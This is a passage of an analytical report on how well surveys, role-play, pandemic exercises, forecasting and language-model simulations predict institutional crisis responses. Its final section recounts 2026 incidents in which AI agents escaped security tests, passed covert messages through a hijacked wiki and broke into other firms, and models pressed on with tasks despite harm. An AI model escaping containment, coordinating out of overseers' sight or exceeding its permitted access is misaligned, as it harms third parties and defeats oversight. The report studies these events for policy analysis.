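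Other comparisons fall between these two. In an experiment that Forster and Neugebauer cite, people received an email, apparently sent to them by mistake, telling someone else about a scholarship. Survey respondents who saw an image of the same email misjudged how often people would respond, but the stakes and the name on the email had similar relative effects in both settings. *Validating a willingness to share measure of a vignette experiment* (2025) reports a weaker match between answers and behaviour. Respondents to a 2022 survey said how willing they would be to donate their social media data for research, and nine months later researchers invited them to do so. Stated willingness had a correlation of 0.28 with donation, accounting for about 8% of the variation in who donated. Attitudes predicted stated willingness better than demographic characteristics did, but demographic characteristics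 were better at predicting who donated.

In *When Do Factorial Survey Experiments Predict Real Behavior?*, Möller and Petzold classify 16 studies that compare vignette answers with real behaviour by how strongly social norms favour one answer and how burdensome the behaviour is. Where the behaviour is easy or the norms are weak, vignettes often identify the factors that influence behaviour but overstate how common it is. Where norms are strong and the behaviour is burdensome, vignettes get both wrong. Their examples are hiring discrimination and compliance with regulation. This is discouraging for AI incidents, since reporting one is an act of regulatory compliance. However, 16 studies across several fields can't settle the matter, and anyone who classifies a study already knows its result, which could bias the classification.

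Exaggeration, like slanted wording, does little harm to a comparison if it affects every institution equally. For two institutions,

> gap in what they do = gap in what they say − difference in how much they exaggerate

In the Milwaukee figures, employers said they were equally willing to hire white and black applicants. But they overstated their willingness by about 12 points more for black applicants, so the real gap was 12 points. Two regulators who both say they would suspend the agent could differ just as much in practice. The World Bank's official permit times had the same weakness, since they told firms little about how long they would wait.

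### Knowing and doing in medicine

When asked what they would do, some people describe what they know they should do, so an answer can reflect their knowledge accurately and still be a wrong forecast of their behaviour. Medical researchers test for this by giving clinicians a case on paper or with a mock patient, then sending a trained visitor, posing as a real patient, to present the same case at their clinics. The difference between how clinicians handle the test case and how they treat the visitor is called the know-do gap. *The know-do gap in quality of health for chronic non-communicable diseases* used this design with rural Chinese clinicians and the symptoms of angina and diabetes, and notes that such gaps are well documented elsewhere.

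Comparing clinicians' vignette answers with how they treat a visitor separates two causes of poor care. Clinicians who get the vignette wrong need training, but those who get it right and still treat the visitor badly already know what to do, so the cause must lie in incentives, time or equipment. The vignette is a good test of knowledge and is misleading only when used to predict what clinicians will do.

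*Irrational Use of Medicine in the Treatment of Presumptive Asthma* shows how a vignette's instructions can widen the gap between answers and behaviour. The researchers told clinicians to treat the mock patient as they would in their own clinic, but to assume they had any equipment and medicine they needed. An official reading the standard case may make a similar assumption without being told to, and answer "We would examine the logs that day" even if the agency has no engineers on call. Researchers using the case could ask who would examine the logs and whether that person works there now.

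Medical evidence is also most limited for emergencies. According to *Surveys in clinical research*, most of the support for vignettes as a measure of clinicians' performance comes from low-risk conditions, although researchers also use them to study attitudes in acute, time-sensitive care. The hospital variant of the standard case is more like emergency care than a routine consultation.

### What could reconcile the results

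Respondents to the Swiss survey had the same seven facts that voters had on a leaflet. The German employers saw a full application the first time and a condensed one the second, and they compared it with different rivals. This is the most obvious difference between the Swiss and German tests, though nobody can say how much of the failure it explains. It also fits the Milwaukee case, where employers heard a description over the telephone and had nobody to compare the man with.

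The effort or money an action takes could also explain why survey answers matched behaviour in some studies and not in others. A Swiss referendum mattered enormously to the immigrant, but voters gave up nothing by choosing either way, just as in the survey. Inviting someone to an interview takes an employer's time. In the studies where answers and conduct differed most, people did whatever was less trouble. Turning a couple away at the desk would have been awkward and lost the owners money, so they served them. Ignoring an application takes no effort, so the Milwaukee employers ignored most of them. In the surveys, owners could say they would refuse the couple, and employers could say they would hire the man, without any of that trouble.

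Forster and Neugebauer's result for education suggests that embarrassment is not the whole explanation, since employers had no reason to be embarrassed about preferring one school record to another. But secrecy probably helped the survey match the vote in Switzerland. The ballot was secret and the survey was online, so neither put much pressure on people to look tolerant. The German employers could reject an applicant without giving a reason, but they rated similar people for researchers who knew their email addresses. An employer who discriminated could do so quietly when hiring but had a strong incentive to avoid it in the survey.

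The Swiss also had the simplest way of turning individual opinions into a decision: each person voted alone and officials counted the votes. An average of survey answers imitates that well. At most of the German firms, recruiters chose apprentices together with colleagues. This can't explain the whole difference between the two studies, because the survey answers of recruiters who decided alone matched their later choices no better.

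### Which case an AI agency resembles

| Condition | Swiss voters | German employers | Agency facing the standard case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | The same short leaflet facts as in the survey | A full application and unknown rivals | Incomplete, disputed and changing by the day |
| Cost of acting | Almost none | Time for interviews | Staff time and possibly a lawsuit |
| Who can see the decision | Nobody | The applicant, without the reasons | Everyone if the agency acts, perhaps nobody if it waits |
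| Who decides | Each voter alone | Usually a recruiter with colleagues | Several offices, sometimes with political leaders |

An agency deciding whether to order the company to suspend the agent differs more from the Swiss voters than the German employers did on every condition. It would therefore be unwise to trust a survey of its staff to predict how likely the agency is to order a suspension or what would influence that decision.

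Unlike this decision, logging a notice or telephoning another agency takes little effort. If Möller and Petzold are right about low-effort behaviour, a survey may be a fair guide to which details prompt an official to do these things. So researchers should report the six responses separately. A regulator's answers about cooperation abroad may deserve some weight even if its answers about punishment deserve none.

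Information is the condition that researchers can do most about. Some officials, such as those in New York, will first learn of an AI incident from a written form. A survey could show officials pairs of completed forms that differ at random in a few entries and ask which they would follow up first. This is nearly the Swiss design, and it uses the document that officials will actually receive. Once the forms start to arrive, researchers could compare the survey answers with the office's record of what it followed up. However, a form covers only the first decision. By the time an agency considers restricting a model, it will also have heard from the company's lawyers and perhaps from the press.

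The consequences of a real decision are harder to reproduce. Market researchers try to reduce hypothetical bias by *incentive alignment*, which means giving the answer real consequences, for example by making respondents buy a product they said they would choose. *Incentive alignment in conjoint analysis* (Schramm, 2025) is a meta-analysis of the technique. Researchers can't expose an official to a real lawsuit, but an agency's director could announce that the staff's answers will become the first draft of the agency's incident procedure. Officials who expect to follow that procedure would have a reason to avoid promising what the agency can't do.

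An agency's answers probably lean towards action because action is more visible than waiting. An order to suspend a model is public, so courts and legislators can examine it, while a decision to wait often leaves no trace outside the office. "We would act" is also the respectable answer, as "we would consider him" was for the employers in Milwaukee. If an official says the agency would act quickly, the researcher should therefore treat that as closer to the most it would do than to the likeliest outcome. An official's admission that the agency would probably do nothing deserves more belief because it is an unwelcome thing to say.

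Surveys of individuals match institutional decisions least well in the number of people deciding. If 70% of an agency's staff would suspend the agent, it doesn't follow that the agency would suspend it 70% of the time, because the director or the governor's office may decide otherwise. A group that role-plays the discussion at least imitates how individual views become one decision, and researchers have separately checked how often such groups reach the same decision as the real parties.

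## Role-play and preparedness scores compared with real decisions

Two forecasting researchers, Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong, ran most of these checks. They disguised real conflicts, asked volunteers to act them out, and compared the volunteers' decisions with the real ones. They call the method *simulated interaction*. The conflicts were mostly disputes over pay, business and money, and none involved AI.

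### Acting out a real dispute

One conflict in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) was a nurses' strike. Management had offered the nurses a much smaller pay rise than it had already given to intensive care nurses and junior doctors. Each role-play group had two managers, two union negotiators and a mediator. Players read their own role, then a shared description of the dispute. The two sides bargained face to face, usually for 45 minutes to an hour, and had to accept the mediator if they had not settled within 30 minutes. Afterwards each player marked the group's decision on a list of possible outcomes or, if time had run out, the decision they thought the group would have reached. The marked decision was the forecast, and it matched the real decision in 18 of 22 groups.

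The order of reading matters because a role changes how people understand the facts. Armstrong (2001), in *Role Playing*, cites an experiment in which 47 pairs read their roles before a law case and 47 pairs read them afterwards, and the two groups reached different outcomes. He recommends about ten sessions, half of them with a second description of the conflict, to check whether the wording affects the result. The share of sessions that end in a given decision is the forecast probability of that decision. If management's offer leads to a strike in four sessions out of five, the forecast is an 80% chance of a strike.

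A forecast counts as correct if the chosen option matches what the real parties did. Green gave the same descriptions and lists to students who simply picked the likeliest outcome, and to game theorists, who study strategic decisions mathematically. Green (2005), in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, combined the results for eight conflicts:

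| Conflict | Guessing at random | Students' judgement | Game theorists | Simulated interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists demand government support | 17% | 5% | 6% | 29% |
| American football players demand a share of revenue | 25% | 13% | 29% | 60% |
| Manufacturer wants to sell appliances in supermarkets | 33% | 15% | 23% | 75% |
| Telephone company resists a takeover | 25% | 29% | 0% | 40% |
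| Steel company's managers disagree about new plants | 33% | 35% | 22% | 59% |
| Employee disputes her pay grade | 25% | 35% | 43% | 60% |
| Iraq and Syria near war over the Euphrates, 1975 | 33% | 51% | 75% | 90% |
| Nurses' strike | 33% | 64% | 50% | 82% |
| Average | 28% | 31% | 31% | 62% |

Simulated interaction did best in every conflict. Before hearing any results, 77 academics, students, police educators and others had guessed that game theorists would get 50% right and role-playing novices 40%.

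The forecasts improve when several groups' decisions are combined. The most common role-played decision matched the real one in seven of the eight conflicts, compared with three for the game theorists. The exception was the Dutch artists' dispute, in which the government gave in to the artists' demands and the most common role-played decision was only similar. To give credit for near misses, Green asked five people to rate how useful each option would have been as a forecast, from 0 to 10. Role-play averaged 6.6 and the game theorists 4.3, barely above the 4.1 expected from random choice. The raters agreed with one another only modestly.

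The *structured analogies* method needs no players. Experts list past conflicts that resemble the new one and how each ended, and an administrator derives a forecast from their lists. *Structured analogies for forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2007) tested the method on eight conflicts and found that 46% of its forecasts were correct, against 32% for experts who used their judgement alone. The figure was 60% for experts who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one. Until recently, no expert could have met both conditions for an incident in which an AI agent breaks out of a test.

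### Objections to the results

Simulated interaction did better than game theorists' judgement in all eight conflicts. If it were no better, that would happen only about once in 250 attempts, so the advantage is unlikely to be luck. The size of the advantage is much less certain. If the eight were a random sample of such conflicts, the true average could plausibly be anywhere from 45% to 79%. But they weren't, because Green and Armstrong chose conflicts they could find information about. Armstrong warned that researchers may pick cases with surprising endings, which would make experts look bad. Green tested for this by comparing the four conflicts that game theorists found easiest with the four they found hardest. Simulated interaction removed about the same share of the theorists' errors in both groups (49% and 45%). This suggests that the advantage doesn't depend much on how hard the conflicts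 were, but it can't show whether they resemble the conflicts people would want to forecast.

The printed lists of possible decisions gave every forecaster some help. Except in the football and nurses' disputes, Green or Armstrong compiled the list after the conflict had ended, when they already knew what to include. Someone who draws up a list for the standard case today might leave out what the company ends up doing. For example, a list limited to reporting, warning and restricting would omit quietly offering the victim money in return for silence.

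Most of the players were students with no experience of the work they were imitating, which if anything makes the result more surprising. It suggests that much of a conflict's outcome depends on what each side wants and can do to the other, and a page of text can convey both. Green also ran two groups of people chosen for relevant experience, such as union negotiators and professional mediators. Neither group reached an agreement in an hour and a half, but both named the real decision when he asked how the dispute would have ended. Two groups are too few to show whether experience helps. Law students decided differently from federal judges in the war crimes experiment, but there each person read a file alone and did not argue with anyone.

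Green and Armstrong also had a stake in the method. In *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment* (2002), Armstrong discloses that he expected reviewers to reject Green's first paper because its findings were unwelcome. With the journal editor's permission, he told Green that the paper would be accepted if Green responded reasonably to the reviewers. Armstrong argues that the design favoured the game theorists because they were volunteers, had unlimited time, and knew that Green would publish their names. However, one choice in the analysis helped role-play. Armstrong dropped a sixth case, about a drug company's board, in which 84% of the game theorists' forecasts were correct, compared with 76% of the role-players'. He dropped it because the board had no opponent to interact with, and he had argued the year before that role-play suits interactions. But this removed the theorists'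 best result, and their average over the remaining five conflicts was the same as chance.

The most serious problem is the lack of independent replication. In 2005 Green could find no research except his own and Armstrong's that compared these methods on real conflicts, and nobody else appears to have repeated the comparison since. Armstrong had asked for a replication by someone who believed in game theory. The game theorists in the study don't seem to have built formal models, so Green compared role-play with their judgement rather than with game theory itself. The 62% figure is the best available estimate for forecasting by role-play, but it comes from two collaborators who had long favoured the method.

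### Exercises with nobody on the other side

RAND's exercises differ from full role-play because one group plays one government and a prepared script takes the place of the other side. Players have to imagine how China would respond.

In *Role thinking* (Green and Armstrong, 2009), 27 naval postgraduate students and 103 undergraduates forecast the decisions in nine conflicts by thinking about the parties' roles, without acting them out. The postgraduates were right 31% of the time and the undergraduates 33%, compared with 28% expected by chance. When groups acted as the parties and dealt with one another, 60% of the forecasts were right. So if a team only imagines what another government would do in an AI crisis, its forecast deserves little more weight than a guess, even if the team consists of experienced officials.

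A group's decision about its own side may be a better guide to what happens in reality. The drug company case that Armstrong dropped is the closest match to a RAND session, since several people played the board of one organisation and talked until they decided. Their accuracy was 76%, compared with 34% for students who only read the case. But this is one case, and the decision depended little on how anyone else would react. It therefore offers only weak support for treating a cabinet exercise as a forecast, and only if the organiser records each group's decision. Intelligence Rising has opposing teams, but its crises have no real counterparts to check the results against.

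The standard case could become a simulated interaction. The victim does not know about the break-in, so it can't bargain with the company at the start. But the company's security staff and lawyers may disagree about whether to call the victim, and players could act out that dispute first. The steel company case shows that the method can work inside one firm. Groups of ten students played a committee of managers who disagreed about investment, and 10 of the 17 groups reached the real decision, to buy two new plants. Most game theorists had predicted that the company would buy none. A later stage could add players for the victim, a regulator and the victim's government, though Armstrong advises keeping the number of parties small. He compared opinion polls with a many-party role-play, a mock convention that a Virginia university held to predict presidential nominees, and each picked the right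 candidate in 8 of 12 contests.

To compare jurisdictions, an exercise could randomly assign half the groups a briefing on Californian law and the other half one on the European code. If the groups with the European briefing called the victim more often, the difference would come from the rules, since the players would otherwise be alike. But the exercise would leave out the habits and politics of real institutions, which students don't bring with them.

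### Two pandemic exercises and what followed

Large official exercises are rarely followed soon afterwards by the kind of event they rehearse, but two pandemic exercises were. In October 2016 the British government held Exercise Cygnus, in which more than 900 people from ministries, the health service and local emergency bodies rehearsed a severe influenza pandemic. Public Health England, the agency that ran it, concluded that the country's plans and capacity were not sufficient for a pandemic that severe. Local officials doubted that care homes and other social services could cope with the patients hospitals planned to discharge. In March and April 2020, English hospitals discharged about 25,000 people to care homes, many without testing them for the new coronavirus.

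From January to August 2019, the US Department of Health and Human Services ran Crimson Contagion, an exercise in which a fictional influenza virus arrived from China and killed 586,000 Americans. The department's draft report, which the *New York Times* published in March 2020, described confusion over which federal agency was in charge, states struggling to obtain supplies, and too little domestic production of protective equipment. In 2020, states competed for masks and ventilators, and in mid-March the White House moved control of the COVID-19 response from the health department to the Federal Emergency Management Agency.

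Both exercises therefore identified weaknesses that appeared in the real pandemic, but they were much less useful for predicting decisions. Cygnus started in the seventh week of an influenza outbreak, after the virus had spread widely, so its players did not have to decide whether to stop it. On 23 March 2020 the British government ordered people to stay at home, a measure that Cygnus had not rehearsed. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded in 2024 that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. An AI exercise with a fixed opening has the same limitation. If the standard case is a break-in at one firm, every group practises for that, and its answers are little help in predicting how it would handle an agent that spreads through thousands of firms.

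The successes should also be discounted somewhat. People remember Cygnus and Crimson Contagion because a pandemic came, and nobody counts the exercises whose warnings never came true. A shortage of equipment in a pandemic is also easy to foresee. Green's studies compared role-players with people who had only read the case, but the pandemic exercises had no such comparison group, so we can't tell whether a few experts could have found the same gaps by reading the scenario for an afternoon.

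### Preparedness scores and deaths from COVID-19

In October 2019, a few months before the pandemic, the Global Health Security Index scored how well countries could prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The United States ranked first and the United Kingdom second. Both this index and the AI Safety Index combine many documents and answers into one grade. The pandemic tested the countries' grades, but AI companies' grades have not yet had such a test.

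*The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* compared two preparedness scores with countries' reported COVID-19 deaths per million people up to July 2020. The scores correlated strongly with each other (0.82) but only weakly with deaths (0.31 and 0.37). Both correlations with deaths were positive, so countries with higher scores tended to report slightly more deaths.

In major European Union countries and the United Kingdom, Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found a correlation of 0.52 between preparedness scores and death rates early in the pandemic, no correlation by the end of 2020, and a correlation of −0.55 by July 2021. Markovic, Salom and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*, attribute much of the early link between higher scores and higher death rates to misclassified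 deaths, older populations and epidemics that began sooner in highly developed countries.

*Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (2024) shows the effect of each correction. The figures below give the change in a country's death rate associated with a 10% higher index score, measured 300 days after the first reported case and adjusted for national income.

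| Deaths counted | Change in death rate | Range consistent with the data |
|---|---|---|
| As reported | 3% higher | 7% lower to 14% higher |
| Corrected for incomplete data | 7% lower | 17% lower to 4% higher |
| Corrected for incomplete data and age | 10% lower | 19% lower to no change |

Only the last result rules out a harmful effect, and it does so narrowly. Better-prepared countries record a larger share of their deaths, so the reported figures made their outcomes look worse by comparison. They also have older populations, and the virus hit older people hardest.

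The study with the fullest correction supports the same conclusion. According to PHCC, a New Zealand public health group, *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19* (Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues, 2023) covered 183 countries and used age-adjusted *excess deaths*, the deaths above the number expected in normal times. The GHS Index website reports that most countries with strong capacities had lower death rates. Some of the researchers work for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helped to create the index, but the 2024 results make it unlikely that this conflict of interest explains the finding.

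The index is thus a modest guide to how countries fared on average and a poor guide to how any single country fared. The United States, ranked first, had a higher death rate than most other rich countries. The index measured capacity, such as laboratories and stockpiles, and a government with that capacity can still make bad decisions.

The reversal suggests that counts of reported incidents can mislead comparisons of AI regulators. In the standard case, a state whose auditors discover the break-in records one incident, while a state without auditors records none. A researcher who compared preparedness scores with reported AI incidents could wrongly conclude that audits increase incidents. Public health researchers could correct their figures because countries count deaths from all causes and can tell when there are more than expected, but there is no equivalent total for AI incidents.

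### Forecasters given a fixed crisis

A researcher can ask outsiders to estimate what will happen in a crisis, instead of asking officials what they would do. Kwong, Bartoux and Acton (2025), in *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks*, tried this at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. In three workshops in 2024, 36 people, including skilled forecasters, nuclear specialists and country experts, read one-page scenarios of crises between the United States and North Korea, Russia or China. Each was set in 2029 and began with 25 deaths. Participants estimated the chance that the conflict would escalate from each step to the next: 100 more deaths, a nuclear alert by the adversary, nuclear use in the region, American nuclear use, and a nuclear attack on a US state. They recorded their estimates privately so that they could share knowledge in discussion without converging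 on one number.

For one of the China crises, the highest and lowest estimates of the probability of an attack on a US state differed by a factor of about 10²⁰. If the crisis happened once a second, one participant's figures would imply an attack after about 11 seconds, and another's would imply a wait of more than 2,000 times the age of the universe. Estimates varied so much that Kwong and colleagues could not say whether crises with North Korea were more dangerous than those with China. Participants' areas of expertise made no difference to their estimates.

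Part of the spread comes from multiplying the probabilities of the steps. Someone who gives each of the five steps a 10% chance gets 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000, while someone who gives each step 1% gets 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion. A tenfold disagreement at each step becomes a 100,000-fold disagreement about the result. Shorter chains have the same problem. Suppose that in the standard case California must learn of the break-in, investigate, and then press the company to suspend the agent. A forecaster who gives each step 80% puts the whole chain at 51%, and one who gives each step 40% puts it at 6%. Researchers should therefore ask about one step at a time and report the steps separately.

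Group medians can hide this spread. In another survey, described by the Harvard Kennedy School, the median expert put the chance of a large-scale nuclear catastrophe by 2045 at 5%. The median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record on geopolitical questions, put it at 1%. A reader who saw only those medians might think the two groups roughly agreed.

The Carnegie participants agreed more about where to intervene. Kwong and colleagues calculated how much a 1% cut in the probability of each step would lower the chance of an attack on a US state, and the ranking of steps was fairly similar in all three workshops. The survey of Swiss voters also showed what affected a decision better than it showed how often people made it. Forecasters who disagreed widely about whether a regulator would act on the standard case might still agree that the most likely obstacle is the regulator never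 hearing of the break-in.

No one can check the nuclear estimates against real events, because the only wartime use of nuclear weapons was in 1945. But AI incidents happen often enough for researchers to score forecasts of the official response.

### Language models as players

Officials have little time for exercises, but a language model can play the same scenario hundreds of times. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the models would choose as people do. In its scenario, set in 2026, Chinese militia boats harass an American carrier group near Taiwan. The researchers gave it to 107 national security experts in 21 teams, then had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 simulate such teams. The main comparison used 80 simulated games.

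Teams could take 21 actions. For 13 of them, the researchers found no statistically significant difference between how often GPT-3.5 and the human teams chose the action. For GPT-4, the newer and more capable model, this was true of 8 actions. With only 21 human teams, the researchers could have missed substantial differences.

The discussions were poor imitations too. The simulated players almost never disagreed, even when the instructions demanded it. Describing all of them as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to what they chose. That would be a serious flaw in a comparison of institutions, which is meant to find out how different kinds of people decide. When the researchers added the president's priorities, which included avoiding escalation, GPT-3.5 became more likely to fire on Chinese vessels.

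These models are now several generations old, and Lamparth and colleagues expected better ones to hold better discussions. Later exercises, such as the CSIS one for members of Congress, have used models as opponents. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026), a George Mason University report, describes a November 2025 game in which ChatGPT 4.0, also an older model, played Russia. Fifteen military representatives of twelve NATO countries responded to a Russian drilling platform in Norwegian waters near Svalbard. The model combined military, legal and media pressure in ways that split the allies, for example by staging footage that presented a Norwegian boarding attempt as aggression.

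The players and four outside specialists on Russia judged the results. They found the pressure realistic but the model too rational. It made no nuclear threats, took no disproportionate risks, and offered Poland better terms on Russian gas shipments that Poland does not receive. Wolfe traces the caution partly to the prompt, which included a penalty for escalation. The prompt also gave weights to Russian institutions but did not describe Putin's personality. In an AI incident exercise, a model's portrayal of the Chinese regulator would likewise depend on how the organisers described it, so organisers with different views of China could get different decisions from the model.

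Lamparth and colleagues compared the models with experts playing a game, and Wolfe asked experts whether the behaviour looked plausible. Neither test measured how well the models predict real decisions. In the conflicts Green and Armstrong studied, experts relying on their judgement predicted the real decision only 32% of the time, so expert approval is weak evidence that a model has predicted correctly. Wolfe accepts that such behaviour is hard to validate.

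A better test would give current models disguised conflicts and compare their decisions with the real ones, as Green did with people. His eight conflicts would no longer be suitable, because he published the descriptions and outcomes and a model may have learned them in training. Green excluded people who recognised a conflict, but a model might draw on what it had read without any sign of doing so. The test would therefore need conflicts that ended after the model's training data did. Groups of students would also need to role-play the same conflicts, to show whether the models do any better.

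## Stated responses and the AI incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, several AI companies disclosed that their agents had escaped security tests and broken into other firms' systems. The incidents resemble the standard case closely enough to compare institutions' actual responses with those that laws, company policies and exercise players had indicated beforehand.

### The incidents

In the largest incident, in July, about 1,200 OpenAI agents were taking a test of hacking skill. OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, but they found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, reports these counts in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). In the spring, OpenAI's agents had also taken over a dormant German-language wiki and used it to pass messages to one another.

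According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), its models entered the systems of three organisations because a contractor's test environment had an internet connection that neither Anthropic nor the contractor knew about. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, dating from January. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests (CNN, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, 2026; The Indian Express, *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, 2026).

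Anthropic's incidents come closest to the standard case. In each, an agent entered outside systems during a security test. The first two victims that Anthropic contacted had not noticed the intrusion. Hugging Face, by contrast, detected its intruder before OpenAI did. The standard case was written after the incidents, so the resemblance is not evidence of foresight.

### Disclosure and delay

| Interval | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic's first three incidents |
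|---|---|---|
| From the break-in to the company's discovery of it | 9 days | At least 12 weeks for the earliest |
| From discovery to telling the victim | At most 1 day | 3 days, for the two organisations it could reach |
| From discovery to publication | 1 day | 6 days |
| From publication to a report by outside investigators | 36 days | Investigation agreed in September |

The OpenAI figures depend on what counts as discovery. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in late May a company team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. On 5 July, after an outage, security staff opened an incident, but the response leaders did not understand the significance of the messages, and the tests resumed. On 20 July the company linked its agents to the break-in at Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026)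 described the earlier episodes as warning signs that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on.

The standard case states that "the company finds out", which omits the eight weeks in which one part of the company knew something that another part needed. Any reporting deadline that runs from discovery, such as California's 15 days, also leaves open when a company counts as having discovered an incident.

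Outside pressure may also explain some of the speed. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared on 16 July, five days before OpenAI came forward. Hugging Face had stopped the attack and told law enforcement without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI confirmed the wiki takeover on 5 September, after outside researchers had found it. Reuters found that the company's leaders had known for weeks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

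Anthropic's victims had not detected anything, so the company could probably have kept quiet for longer. It began searching its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, and halted all its cybersecurity tests that day. It found the three incidents on 24 July, contacted the victims on 27 July and published on 30 July. This is the best available evidence of what a company does in the standard case. But it comes from one company, just after a rival had disclosed something worse, so it doesn't show what Anthropic would have done otherwise.

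Most incidents may never become public. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state's complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing in more than 80 incidents, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If that is right, the public knows about roughly a third of these incidents, probably the most serious or the hardest to hide.

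### Outside investigators and a revised account

OpenAI invited METR to investigate while its own investigation was still under way. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at the company over three visits. Their investigation covered 26 June to 13 July. It excluded the earlier incidents in training, the agents' later breach of OpenAI's own research computers, and how OpenAI had handled the affair.

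METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. METR states that, apart from the removals it notes, OpenAI took out nothing important to its conclusions. METR also admits that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of its drafting decisions, though it stands by the findings.

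The report therefore provides good evidence about how the agents behaved that week but none about OpenAI's management. According to The Decoder, METR proposes that AI companies log incidents systematically and submit the worst ones to deeper investigation, ideally by independent researchers.

Anthropic's account changed within weeks. In July the company judged its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, blaming the test environment more than the models' conduct. Its September assessment describes two kinds of misaligned behaviour. The models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and they recklessly pursued their task when doing so could cause harm. Anthropic conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on their own statements.

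The July search had also missed some records. After finding the fourth incident in them, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. It also gave METR wide access for an initial eight weeks. An official classifying these incidents in early August would have had good reason to choose "misconfigured test", but by mid-September Anthropic no longer accepted that description. Under criteria like those of Gomez and colleagues, which call for escalation after any loss of the developer's control, reclassifying the incidents could change the official response.

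### What public authorities did

California's reporting law did not cover the hack, but Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), summarising POLITICO, reported that Bonta had opened an investigation and had been following the incident from the start. Bonta had unusual leverage because OpenAI had accepted binding security commitments in 2025 when the state cleared its restructuring.

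Bonta served a subpoena on 30 September and sued on 16 November, 118 days after OpenAI's disclosure. Xinhua lists two legal grounds, California's general law against unfair business practices and public nuisance. The state wants a court to order changes, make OpenAI give up profits, and impose a penalty of $2,500 per violation on each defendant. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

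Fifteen other states wrote to OpenAI demanding that it preserve its records, protect employees who report wrongdoing, and stop the tests until it could show they were safe. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says OpenAI had "released" the model, but the main model was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. The US Federal Trade Commission confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026).

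The European Commission responded gradually. On 31 July an official said that both companies had informed the Commission before going public, according to *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*. This is consistent with GovAI's statement that OpenAI had notified EU authorities. The Commission could not yet fine anyone for the break-ins because its enforcement powers began on 2 August, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Next Web reported that the unit responsible had 36 people.

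By 7 September the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI on the German wiki, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). A spokesperson would not say when it had arrived, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI reported "without undue delay", as the Act requires. In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported formal requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. The AI Office had found that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient, according to *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of the Euronews article. On 6 December, 138 days after OpenAI's disclosure, the Commission was still assessing the replies, and formal proceedings could open that month, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI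 and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026).

Britain was involved mainly through an incident in its own testing. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test in which the Institute had deliberately given it internet access. No British authority appears to have opened formal proceedings against a company.

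The Chinese government appears to have made no statement about these incidents. Xinhua, the state news agency, reported the Californian suit without comment. But in September the United States announced a dialogue on AI with China and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

ThaiCERT, Thailand's national cybersecurity team, published a notice on 31 July, *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026), though nothing suggests that the agents had attacked anyone there. Warning the public takes little effort, and Thailand did it before most authorities took any formal step.

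### The June order against Anthropic

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and Anthropic restored them on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The order does not belong in this record because it can't have been a response to Anthropic's incidents. Some of them had already happened by 12 June, but Anthropic did not find them until late July and August.

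The order shows that the federal government could take a model off the market within days, using a power that appears in no AI reporting law. No government appears to have ordered OpenAI or Anthropic to withdraw a model from sale after the July disclosures. Someone who counted the order as a response to the break-ins could mistakenly conclude that the federal government reacts to AI incidents by withdrawing models.

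### Earlier statements beside the record

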